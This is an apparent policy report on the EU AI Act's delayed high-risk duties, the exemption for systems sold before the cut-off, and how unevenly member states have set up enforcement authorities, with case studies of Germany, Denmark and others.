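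Soares (2026) collected objections in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* while the AI Omnibus was still under negotiation. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, also gave the example of a hiring system, which she warned could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole". He and Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory expected companies to rush risky systems onto the market before the deadline.

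Companies have an incentive to sell early, since one early sale is enough to secure the exemption. But nobody has yet shown that they are acting on it, and some have reasons not to. A large employer may insist on a tool that meets the high-risk requirements whether or not the law demands it, and a provider that wants to keep its exemption has to be careful about improving its product.

### Whether software updates end the exemption

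Few companies leave their software unchanged for years, so updates might eventually bring most exempt systems under the Act. Whether they do depends on what counts as a significant change. The preamble equates it with a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change that turns an approved high-risk system into a new one. A change qualifies if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

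Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applied this test to a tool much like the one here. His paper is for the think tank CERRE, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series. His cases show how much the test leaves open:

- **New functions.** The employer adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos, and also starts using the tool to choose staff for promotion. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification.
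- **A new underlying model.** The provider replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer one, which makes its predictions much more or less accurate. Schnurr leaves this open, but it would be difficult to argue that nothing significant had changed.
- **Retraining.** The employer retrains the tool every so often on the last twelve months of applications. This is routine maintenance, yet it can shift the results for different demographic groups.
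- **New settings.** The employer changes the weight of each criterion or lowers the score needed for the shortlist. Different people get interviews, but the code and the training data stay the same.
- **More vacancies.** The employer uses the tool for every job it advertises instead of only entry-level ones. The design is the same, but the tool now affects many more people. Article 111 mentions only changes of design, whereas the preamble to the original Act adds changes of purpose.

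The test is also hard to apply to a system that is exempt under Article 111. It compares the changed system with its original conformity assessment, but the October 2026 tool never had one. On a strict reading, none of the tool's updates count as planned, so any update that affects the high-risk requirements ends the exemption. A lenient authority could reply that it is impossible to tell whether an update affects compliance when the tool never had to comply. The strict reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but the Commission had not finished its guidelines on the question when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

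The exemption will probably last longest for the simplest tools. A tool built on another company's language model will need a new model every few years, because developers withdraw old ones. A program that awards points for qualifications and years of experience can run unchanged for a decade, and it can be just as unfair. Providers of exempt tools also have a reason to put off large improvements, including ones that would make the ranking fairer.

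The Commission faces an awkward choice in deciding which updates its guidelines should count as substantial modifications. Schnurr wants most routine updates to stay below the threshold, so that companies do not avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. That is reasonable for a system that has already passed one. But an exempt system loses its exemption at the same threshold, so a high threshold would also help companies that have never had to comply. Schnurr also suggests checking from time to time whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, which would be especially useful for exempt systems.

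The threshold also matters to employers. If the retail chain itself substantially modifies a high-risk system, it legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Adding the video feature could therefore make the chain responsible for the system's conformity assessment.

### The case for waiting

Supporters of the delay argue that the duties would not have worked in August 2026. With no standard on bias, the seller of the hiring tool would have had to decide how large a gap between men's and women's scores was acceptable. A competitor could have picked a looser test, and authorities in different countries could have disagreed about whether either test was adequate. The retail chain would then have bought a tool with a CE mark without knowing how strictly it had been tested for bias.

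The European Union made this argument in the AI Omnibus, warning of sharply higher costs and "uneven application of the rules across Member States". Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, called the deal a pragmatic recognition that the Act cannot work without standards, guidance and compliance tools. Even the EU's data protection authorities, who worried about the delay, accepted that some of the reasons for it were "at least partially objective", according to a summary on the Romanian authority's site, dataprotection.ro.

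Many businesses supported the delay. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based companies were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause. Annex III also covers the AI that banks use to score borrowers, and Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time. Banks still had to start telling customers in August 2026 when they were dealing with a chatbot. Deployers, such as banks and employers, had a particular reason to want a delay. They can follow instructions and oversee a system properly only if the provider has explained how it works, and providers were waiting for standards.

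In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli considers the gaps in national enforcement a stronger reason for delay than the late voluntary standards, because the law cannot operate without enforcers. Those gaps also mean the rejected applicant has lost less from the postponement so far, since a country with no working authority could not have enforced the provider's duties.

None of these reasons explains why tools launched during the delay should be exempt afterwards. The legislators could have moved the start of the duties to December 2027 and left the cut-off at August 2026, much as the original Act did for AI in products. The seller of the hiring tool would then have had 14 months to make it comply. The seller might have had to pay to redesign the tool once the standards arrived, but it launched the tool knowing that the duties were coming.

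### More time for the same problems

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, criticizes both the original Act and the way the EU changed it. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (September 2026), Raposo argues that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that its main faults lie in its design. The same standards must cover healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that suits one field may mean little in another. Too few notified bodies can assess products under several laws at once. Companies that join a regulatory sandbox accept close scrutiny and get little in return. They avoid fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith, but remain liable for any harm they cause. Raposo argues that moving the dates fixes none of these problems and gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain".

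The shortage of notified bodies does not affect the hiring tool, which does not need one, but the problem with standards does. A general standard on bias may leave open how much difference between groups of applicants is acceptable. More time will produce the missing standards, but they may not be specific enough.

Raposo is probably too pessimistic about the delay itself. A company that has most of the standards is in a better position than one that has none, even if the standards are imperfect. The AI Omnibus also addressed some of the overlap between laws. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where AI in certain products is exempt from parts of the AI Act because product law already gives equal protection. This doesn't help with recruitment, which has no product law of its own.

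### The objections from civil society

Rights groups opposed the delay for nearly the opposite reason. They valued the Act's protections and thought the EU was weakening them before anyone had tried them. Before the Commission published its proposal, 127 organisations and trade unions signed Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, warning of threats to the laws that stop AI systems from deciding people's "life opportunities". In April 2026, 41 organisations and experts signed EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), asking the EU to reject the AI Omnibus outright.

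After the deal, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by several groups, objected that a later start leaves people exposed to harm that is happening now, because employers, schools, police forces and public services already use AI. The analysis also criticised the lack of a proper impact assessment and the shorter registration form for systems whose providers consider them low-risk. It opposed the wider permission to use sensitive data in bias checks because this could make such data a normal part of AI development.

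The objection to using sensitive data is hard to reconcile with the demand for fair systems, because a provider often cannot tell whether a ranking disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. The objection about present harm is stronger, though the immediate loss is smaller than it appears from the text of the Act, because older laws still apply and some countries have no authorities in place. The exemption for existing systems does more lasting damage. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* records that the EU's data protection authorities objected in 2021 to exempting systems already on the market. The AI Omnibus widened that exemption.

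The delay is also unfair to companies that prepared on time. A provider that paid for bias tests and documentation to meet the August 2026 deadline now competes with the seller of the October tool, who can skip that work and may never have to do it. The early provider can advertise a safer product and update it freely after 2027, but if employers choose mainly on price, it would have done better to wait.

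AlgorithmWatch and its partners warn that powerful companies can now treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. Providers deciding in 2027 whether to pay for compliance will have to consider that the EU may postpone the duties again. If enough of them count on another delay, few will be ready in December 2027, and their lack of preparation will become an argument for granting one.

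## How far have member states set up enforcement?

The AI Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but not the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the Act. A year after that deadline, at least ten of the 27 member states had legally named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. A named authority may still lack the powers or the staff to do its job. Among those ten, Denmark had nobody to supervise some rules that already applied, and Germany planned no new posts for the agency at the centre of its system.

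### Ten states out of 27

Most states were far from ready when the deadline arrived. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) reports that, as of 23 July 2025, 21 states had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had announced no authorities. Plans were available for the other 14, but two were unofficial. A minor party had written Bulgaria's, and Germany's was a draft from before that year's federal election.

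Progress over the next year was slow. A September 2025 survey of 18 countries by the research firm Cullen International, *Only a few countries have designated AI Act enforcement authorities* (2025), found that few had named the authorities that would enforce the Act. Marcelin (2026) told members of the European Parliament in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that the Commission's public list of single points of contact covered eight of the 27 member states in March 2026.

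The clearest count comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act country by country. On 17 June 2026 it sorted the states into three groups:

- Nine had designated both kinds of authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia.
- Twelve were partly ready, usually because they had a bill or had announced a choice. They included France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain.
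- Six had designated neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

Germany's law took effect on 29 July, which brings the total to ten member states, counted the same way. Poland may have followed, since the lower house of its parliament passed its bill in June.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 72 bodies as of 1 September 2026 across 30 countries, the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Of these, 41 are market surveillance authorities and 28 are notifying authorities. The figures do not show how many states have met their obligation, and they probably leave out many specialised regulators, because Ireland alone has named 15 market surveillance authorities. The database also lists the telecoms regulators of Austria and Belgium as their countries' main AI supervisors, although in June neither country had formally appointed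 anyone.

### Why the trackers disagree

A government usually passes through several stages before its authority appears on every list:

- The government announces a choice. In September 2025 a Portuguese secretary of state named the communications authority as the future supervisor, which did not give that authority any powers.
- The government proposes a law. France, Sweden and the Czech Republic had reached this point by June 2026.
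- A law or decree takes effect and designates the authority. Finland's law did so on 1 January 2026.
- The government notifies the Commission, which adds the single point of contact to its public list.

Pliauškaitė's *EU AI Act Regulatory Directory* separates official designations from bodies named only in a bill or an announcement. The Future of Life Institute's tracker puts bills and announcements in the same middle group, so Poland, whose bill is halfway through parliament, counts the same as Portugal, which has made an announcement.

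The Commission's list depends on notification and matches the legal position poorly. In April 2026 the Commission marked three of its eight entries, those for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting final adoption. The entries for Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta were blank, although the Future of Life Institute counts all four as having designated both authorities, and Denmark's law had been in force for eight months. Cabas Arráiz attributes the missing names to administrative lag while notifications go through. Conversely, the Commission listed Latvia's consumer protection centre without reservation, while the Future of Life Institute's June entry describes only a ministry report that suggested the centre for the role.

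Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) found national AI laws in force in only four of 21 states in June 2026: Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia. This count differs from the Future of Life Institute's partly because it covers fewer countries, and partly because states can designate authorities through other legal instruments. Hungary used a government decree and Ireland a statutory instrument, a rule that a minister makes without a new act of parliament.

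The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives the highest figure and concludes that all member states complied with the duty to notify. That conclusion is inconsistent with the blanks on the Commission's list. The 2,000 are the bodies that already enforce product rules across the EU, in 38 categories that include cosmetics, tobacco and textile labels. They include the Greek recycling agency and an economic inspectorate in Madeira. Some of these bodies will have to deal with AI in the products they supervise, but many supervise products that Annex I does not cover. The total reflects the size of Europe's product-safety administration and is not evidence that states have prepared for the AI Act.

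States did much better with a related requirement, to list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. All 27 have done so, and CMS counted 208 bodies. This was far easier, since the bodies already existed and governments only had to identify them.

### One regulator or fifteen

The Act lets each member state choose its own enforcement structure. The table compares eleven states, mostly using the Future of Life Institute's June 2026 entries, with the information on Germany updated to July.

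| Country | Who supervises AI systems | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | The Commissioner of Communications, who is also the notifying authority | Designated |
| Hungary | The Minister for Enterprise Development | Decree of 2025 |
| Italy | The National Cybersecurity Agency, with financial supervisors | Law in force since 10 October 2025 |
| Denmark | The Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the Court Administration | Law in force since 2 August 2025, with gaps |
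| Finland | Existing sectoral bodies, with the transport and communications agency as contact | Law in force since 1 January 2026 |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies, with the enterprise minister as contact | Statutory instrument of 2025, with a further bill pending |
| Germany | The Bundesnetzagentur, with product, financial, media and state authorities | Law in force since 29 July 2026 |
| Spain | A dedicated AI agency, with sectoral authorities | Bill |
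| Poland | A new Commission on Development and Safety of AI | Bill, passed by the lower house on 11 June 2026 |
| France | Existing sectoral bodies, coordinated by the consumer protection directorate | Bill |
| Netherlands | Ten sectoral bodies | Draft published in April 2026 |

A single regulator is easy for companies and complainants to find, and it avoids conflicting interpretations of the law between regulators. But Cyprus's communications commissioner will have to judge AI in hospitals, banks and schools, and few offices have staff who know all three. Ireland and Finland have instead divided enforcement among several regulators. Finland's medicines agency already understands medical devices and its energy authority understands power grids, so each needs to learn only about AI. However, somebody has to ensure that Ireland's 15 bodies interpret the Act the same way.

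Cabas Arráiz classes two-thirds of the 30 countries as "federated", meaning they divide powers among existing regulators, and about a quarter as centralised. The distinction is not clear-cut. The database lists Germany and the Netherlands as centralised, but German law leaves many other authorities in charge of their own sectors, and the Dutch draft law names ten authorities.

The Act also requires authorities to act independently and impartially. Hungary chose a minister whose job is to promote enterprise, which may conflict with that requirement. Ireland's minister has a smaller role, mainly as the contact point and as one of four notifying authorities. The government planned to transfer the contact role to a new National AI Office by August 2026.

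Ireland also named its enforcement authorities promptly, but its government declared the country ready before legislation on their powers and on sanctions was finished. Euronews' *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* (2025) reported in September 2025 that the government counted Ireland among the few states fully ready to enforce the Act. Nine months later, Cullen International still listed Ireland among the states with a pending bill, and every bill in that group dealt with the authorities' powers and with sanctions.

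### Germany: a law a year late

Germany was among the slowest large states to begin setting up enforcement, but by the summer of 2026 it was ahead of France, Spain and Poland. After the February 2025 election, the previous government's draft no longer served as the basis for legislation. The new digital ministry, the BMDS, produced its own draft in September 2025, after the deadline had passed.

Germany's cabinet adopted a bill on 10 February 2026 and sent it three days later to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the 16 federal states, as especially urgent. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger presented it to the Bundestag, the lower house, on 20 March. His speech, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger* (Wildberger, 2026), opened with a Munich founder whose first customer was American, which he attributed to faster and simpler rules in the United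 States. The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June, and the Bundesrat had cleared it by 10 July. It took effect on 29 July, four days before the AI Act's transparency duties began to apply.

The law gives the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulated telecoms, energy networks and online platforms. It is now the single point of contact, receives complaints, and acts as the market surveillance authority for areas that had no regulator of their own, including some AI in workplaces and critical infrastructure (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It also coordinates the other authorities. The financial supervisor BaFin is responsible for AI in finance, product authorities for AI in the products they oversee, and the states' media authorities for AI in the media.

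The Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the bill as the government sent it to parliament, divides supervision in a complicated way. If several German employers bought the CV-ranking tool from the previous section, the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise its use by a retail chain. A state's own authority would supervise its use by a state university, because the bill leaves AI in state bodies to the states. BaFin would supervise a bank's credit-scoring system, but probably not its recruitment software, since hiring staff is not directly connected with a regulated financial activity.

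The bill creates an independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur for AI in policing, border control and the courts. Supervision of state police forces is again left to the states. The Bundesnetzagentur may act against federal tax offices only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two cannot agree in time, the ministry takes over the case and would then be judging its own administration.

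Germany's parliament tried to limit the confusion through a committee amendment, recorded by the Bundestag, that added a joint federal and state committee to coordinate the authorities. The states may also delegate supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur. Before the law passed, the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) welcomed the single contact point for start-ups in its briefing *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026), but noted that 16 state authorities would remain responsible in fields such as education and social services.

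### German posts and German money

The German bill contains an unusually precise estimate of what enforcement requires. The government calculated that the Bundesnetzagentur needs 33.2 posts for the specialist work and 9.8 for support functions, or 43 in all. Other federal bodies need more:

| Body | Additional posts |
|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 43 |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 |
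| Central office for information technology in the security sector | 8 |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 |

The federal data protection commissioner would need about €1 million a year, and BaFin has separate funding rules. Besides staff costs, the Bundesnetzagentur would need €6.3 million a year for computer systems, a regulatory sandbox and a link to the EU database. The German government put the total cost to public administration at about €49 million a year. The federal government would pay €15.9 million of that, and the states and municipalities the other €33.1 million.

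The request for 43 posts is modest, given that they would cover a large share of the AI systems sold in Germany, the EU's biggest economy. For comparison, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's unit for evaluating general-purpose models had 36 staff in July 2026.

The Bundesnetzagentur may not get the posts it needs. The bill left posts and funding to later budget negotiations. Four weeks after the law took effect, Moraht (2026) reported in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* ("supervision without supervisors") that the government planned no additional posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms, despite its new duties under the AI Act and other digital laws. Moraht described the gap between the planned posts and the calculated need as huge.

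The agency can still do some work with its current staff. It ran an AI Service Desk for companies before the law passed, and the heaviest work will come only when the high-risk duties start in December 2027. But if the 2027 budget contains no posts either, the agency will have little time to recruit and train people before then. Specialists who can examine a hiring model for bias are hard to find at public-sector salaries.

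A thinly staffed authority also has less control over real-world tests of high-risk AI systems. Under the cabinet's draft, a company that applies to run such a test has permission if the authority does not reply within 30 days. This protects companies from slow officials, but applications that the authority is too busy to answer in time are approved automatically.

When the Bundestag passed the law, it also adopted a resolution calling for effective and uniform market surveillance, printed with its *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In it, the Bundestag asked the government to measure, "within available budget funds", how useful the Bundesnetzagentur's advice to companies is, but did not ask it to measure inspections or the handling of complaints. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, called for a rapid build-up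 of both market surveillance and the procedures for approving notified bodies, in a statement carried by Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026). Its members test products for a living and so have a commercial interest in the approval procedures, though manufacturers need those approvals too.

### Denmark: named authorities, missing powers

Denmark looked like a model pupil. Its Law No. 467 took effect on 2 August 2025, the very day of the deadline, and named the Agency for Digital Government as notifying authority, coordinating market surveillance authority and single point of contact. The data protection authority and the Court Administration became market surveillance authorities alongside it. (The Future of Life Institute's table credits Italy with the first national implementing law, but Italy's took effect two months later.)

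Yet on 6 August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper's copy of a news agency story, reported that Denmark had no supervisor, four days after the duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes began to apply. The digital ministry confirmed that it was still choosing the authorities. The previous government had introduced a bill on supervision, but it lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026.

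Both accounts can be true. Most likely, the 2025 law gave the three authorities powers over the parts of the Act that applied at the time, chiefly the bans, and the government left the later duties to a second law. If so, a Dane could complain to an authority about a banned emotion-recognition system at work but not about an unlabelled deepfake. B.T.'s summary, that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor, is right about the transparency rules but too broad for the Act as a whole.

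Johan Busse, who chairs the Danish Data Ethics Council, complained that people who find an unlabelled deepfake have no real way to seek redress. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry said that companies cannot put off compliance until the next parliamentary year and should be able to expect authorities that can guide them. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill as early as possible in the parliamentary year that began in October 2026.

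The Future of Life Institute's count places Denmark in the best-prepared group, but it covers whether a state has designated its authorities, not which rules those authorities can enforce. The other eight states in the group may have similar gaps in their enforcement powers.

### Spain, Poland, France and the Netherlands

Spain set up a dedicated AI agency, AESIA, in 2023, a year before the EU adopted the Act. According to CMS, the Spanish bill would put AESIA in charge of most of the bans, the transparency duties and five of the eight high-risk areas, from biometrics to essential services. That bill was still pending in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute describes AESIA as already designated for market surveillance, but the Commission listed the designation as provisional, and no notifying authority was in place. Germany, by contrast, has finished its law but has no organisation that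 exists only to supervise AI.

Poland has chosen to create a new regulator. As of 17 June 2026, the bill still had to go through the upper house. It would make the new commission the market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and the digital minister the notifying authority. Even after the law took effect, the commission would need members, staff and procedures, which an existing telecoms regulator would already have, before it could open a case.

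A French bill, which had not passed as of June 2026, would extend the powers of regulators that already have inspectors. The directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control would coordinate them. France could begin enforcement fairly quickly once parliament adopts the bill, though consumer inspectors will first have to learn how to examine a machine-learning system.

The Dutch government published its draft in April 2026, eight months after the deadline. Under the draft, ten authorities would each handle market surveillance and notification in their own sectors. The data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate would share the coordinating role, with the inspectorate as the contact point. These two bodies had already published joint recommendations on how to organise supervision.

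Austria, one of the six states with no designated authority in June, has a problem similar to Spain's. Its telecoms regulator runs an AI service desk that helps companies understand their duties under the Act, but the desk has no power to investigate companies or enforce those duties.

Some national supervisors have started work. On 18 November 2026, governments exchanged experience on market surveillance and banned practices at a meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half serve to apply the AI Act. National parliaments are evidently devoting much of their attention on AI to applying it, even if they are late.

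### Why so many states were late

Elections explain part of the delay. Germany had to start again under a new government in 2025, and Denmark lost its second bill in 2026. But the election explains only the first part of Germany's delay, because the new ministry had a draft ready by September 2025 and the law still took another ten and a half months.

The Act's breadth made enforcement hard to set up. It covers banking, medicine, policing, schools and a dozen kinds of product, so a government that wants to use its existing regulators must divide responsibility among them. Latvia's ministry suggested 12 to 14 market surveillance authorities. Cyprus avoided the problem by choosing one. LexisNexis quoted Stavros Tsiakkouris, a Cypriot official, as saying that "the institutional structures vary in each country, and we need to respect them".

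Rivalry between ministries probably slowed some countries, though direct evidence is scarce. Pinto notes that ministries may have discussed these matters in confidential meetings. The German bill does look like the result of bargaining, above all because it lets the finance ministry take over cases about its own tax offices. A government that wanted only the most effective supervisor would have had no reason to include that rule.

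A shortage of money is better documented, at least in Germany, where the government calculated how many posts it needed but planned none for the area concerned. The German states and municipalities bear two-thirds of the estimated cost, which gives them reason to be cautious about new tasks. A shortage of money helps explain why some authorities exist mainly on paper, but not why a member state failed to name one at all, since naming an authority costs almost nothing.

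The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties more than three months after the missed deadline, so the postponement cannot have caused governments to miss it, though the industry campaign for a pause may have led some to expect one. The postponement probably had a greater effect over the following year. LexisNexis reported that the proposal would give states more time to prepare, and a minister with a crowded legislative programme could reasonably conclude that AI supervision was no longer urgent. That was largely true for hiring software and medical devices. But the bans and the transparency duties kept their original dates, so any government that waited for the high-risk rules also delayed supervising these.

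## Does uneven national enforcement weaken the law?

An EU regulation binds companies from the day it applies, even in a country that has named no authority to enforce it. Bulgaria had not named one for the AI Act by June 2026, so nobody there had the job of finding breaches and acting on them. A Bulgarian employer still may not use software that reads its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and a Bulgarian court must treat any other use as illegal.

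To fill that gap, each country must not only name an authority but also pass a law that sets penalties and gives its authorities their powers, as Euronews explained before the August 2025 deadline. The AI Act's fines are maximum amounts, which national law has to turn into penalties that an authority can impose.

### What a country loses without an authority

The table lists the main tasks and who might do part of the work instead.

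| Task | In a country without the authority | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving complaints | Nobody in the country has to accept them | The AI Office, for systems in its charge |
| Inspections | Nobody can demand documents, data sets or source code under the Act | Data protection authorities, under their own law |
| Fines | Nobody can impose the Act's penalties | Fines under other laws, such as the GDPR |
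| Reports of serious incidents | From December 2027, most providers of high-risk systems have nowhere to send them | The AI Office, for systems in its charge |
| Approval of notified bodies | Local testing firms may be unable to get approval | Authorities that approve testing firms under product law |

The loss of complaints may be the most serious effect of uneven national enforcement. The European Commission calls complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement, which is plausible for systems used inside a company. An inspector can buy a toy in a shop and test it, but usually learns about software that scores call-centre staff only if one of them reports it.

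If a country has no authority in place to receive incident reports, regulators elsewhere may not hear about a fault in a system that their own hospitals or employers use. Under Article 73 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must normally report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it occurred within 15 days, or within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. This problem will arise only once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply.

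The enforcement gap is narrower for some kinds of AI than for others. Medical devices and banking already have regulators that can oversee the AI in their fields, so even a country that hasn't named an authority has an obvious candidate. Recruitment and school admissions usually have no such regulator. Failing to name an authority therefore does the most harm in the areas where older product rules protect people least.

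### A banned system in a country with no authority

Suppose a company sells call centres a tool that listens to employees and scores how cheerful they sound. The tool falls under the ban on emotion recognition at work. If the company sells it only in Bulgaria, and is itself Bulgarian, no authority elsewhere has an obvious reason to step in. If the company also sells it in Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur can start a procedure that reaches Bulgaria. Articles 79 and 81 of the Act set out the steps:

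1. The German authority examines the tool if it has good reason to think that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.
2. If the tool breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The company must do this everywhere in the EU where it has sold the tool.
3. If the company does not comply, the authority bans or restricts the tool in Germany and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
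4. The other states and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody objects, the German measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other states must restrict the tool too.
5. If somebody objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. It has six months from the German notification, or 60 days for a banned practice, and every member state must follow its decision.

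A company that obeys the first order will therefore withdraw the tool in Bulgaria within weeks, although no Bulgarian official has acted. A company that refuses is harder to stop, because Germany can remove the tool only from its own market. Bulgarian officials have to remove it from theirs, and the procedure doesn't let anyone else do it for them.

This safeguard procedure spreads strict decisions but doesn't correct lenient ones. When one authority restricts a system, the rest must respond, so one active regulator in a large market can protect people across the EU from a product sold in every member state. But an authority that ignores a complaint has nothing to notify, and the others cannot object. Uneven enforcement does the most damage when a system is local, such as a scoring program that one government commissioned for its own welfare offices.

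Employees could also go to court themselves. In 2002 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about mislabelled grapes, that a trader must be able to sue a competitor for breaking an EU regulation on fruit quality. A rival software company might use the same argument against the seller of the call-centre tool. It is less certain whether an individual can sue over a breach of the AI Act. Peers's regularly updated summary, *Digital Services Act* (2026), notes that the courts have not yet settled this question for the EU's law on online platforms either, although that law has applied in full since February 2024.

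Consumer organisations have a clearer route, because the AI Act was added to the list of laws over which they may bring collective actions. But call-centre workers and job applicants are not acting as consumers. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software sold from 9 December 2026, help people who suffer injury, damaged property or lost data, but do not cover discrimination.

For now, data protection authorities are probably the best substitute. Every member state has one, and they can already impose fines. In 2022, three years before the AI Act's ban took effect, Hungary's authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (more than €600,000 at the time) over software that analysed emotions in recorded customer calls. These authorities can order a company to stop using people's data, but they cannot impose the AI Act's higher fines unless their governments have appointed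 them to enforce the Act.

### Choosing a lenient country

Critics of national enforcement often point to the GDPR. Under that law, a company operating across the EU deals mainly with a lead authority in the country where it has its main European base. This "one-stop shop" spares companies 27 separate investigations. It also sent most of the largest cases to Ireland, where Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok have their European headquarters. Amazon's cases went to Luxembourg.

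In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that Ireland had not resolved 98% of the major cross-border GDPR cases it led. The privacy group noyb filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, and Ireland announced the resulting fines, €390 million in total, in January 2023. Ireland had proposed far smaller fines, but the other national authorities overruled it through the European Data Protection Board, where they sit together. The Board intervened again in the case that led to Meta's €1.2 billion fine in May 2023, in which Ireland's draft decision had contained no fine.

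These cases are clearer evidence of a bottleneck than of companies choosing a country for its weak regulator. The technology companies had moved to Ireland for its low taxes and English-speaking workforce, mostly years before the GDPR. Still, the effect on a person in Spain or Austria with a complaint was much the same, because the outcome depended on a regulator in Dublin.

Companies have less to gain from choosing where to base themselves under the AI Act than under the GDPR. Marcelin points out that the two laws have different enforcement models, and the most important difference here is that the AI Act has no lead authority for ordinary AI systems. The Bundesnetzagentur can investigate a hiring tool sold in Germany wherever the seller is based. A company that moved to a lenient country would face weaker enforcement only on its sales there, and it would get that benefit without moving.

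Companies can still choose between countries in some cases. A manufacturer that needs an outside assessment may hire a notified body in any member state, so if one country supervises its notified bodies badly, those bodies could attract business from the whole EU. A company can also choose where to apply for a regulatory sandbox. There is no good evidence so far that a company has picked a country because its AI authority is weak, but few have had a reason to, since the high-risk duties are still a year away.

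### Conflicting interpretations

Most of the national plans that Pinto studied in July 2025 put one authority in charge of approving notified bodies but split market surveillance among several regulators. Companies may therefore face different interpretations of the Act within a single country as well as between countries.

National authorities could disagree about a tool that watches employees through a webcam and reports whether they are "engaged". One might allow it because it considers engagement a form of attention rather than an emotion, while another might ban it for inferring boredom and enthusiasm. If the second authority restricts the tool, the first can object and the Commission must decide. There is no similar procedure if the two agree that the tool is illegal but one fines the company €5 million and the other sends a letter. The Court of Justice can settle what the law means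 for everyone, but only after a dispute reaches it, which often takes years.

A company that sells throughout the EU must in practice meet the standard of the strictest active regulator, because that regulator's order can affect all 27 markets. Uneven enforcement can therefore raise costs for large sellers while leaving people in some countries unprotected against small local sellers.

Lawyers and officials expect national authorities to interpret the AI Act in conflicting ways, but hardly anyone has observed this so far. The authorities have made too few known decisions for conflicts to arise. No national fine under the Act seems to have become widely known by early December 2026, though authorities report their measures to the Commission only once a year and small cases may have gone unnoticed. The Act's timetable helps explain the lack of cases. The bans have applied since February 2025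 and the rules on penalties since August 2025, but the chapter on market surveillance, which includes the right to complain and the safeguard procedure, began to apply only in August 2026.

Access to enforcement is already visibly unequal. The duty to label deepfakes took effect on the same day in Germany and Bulgaria. Germany had a law and a regulator in place four days earlier, but as of June, Bulgaria had not named any authority to receive complaints. The rule therefore protected people better in Germany than in Bulgaria, even though the two countries did not interpret it differently.

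### Queues for certification

A testing firm that wants to become a notified body has to apply in the country where it is established. If that country has no notifying authority, the firm cannot apply to another country's. Manufacturers there can still reach the market by hiring a foreign notified body, but they wait longer because there are fewer assessors.

The AI Omnibus deals with part of this problem. For AI in regulated products, the authority that already approves testing firms under a product law also handles their combined application for AI by default, unless the government picks another. A country that has not picked an authority can therefore still process an application from a firm that tests medical devices, if the medical device law provides for the combined procedure. The default does not help firms that want to assess biometric systems, because no older product law covers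 those systems.

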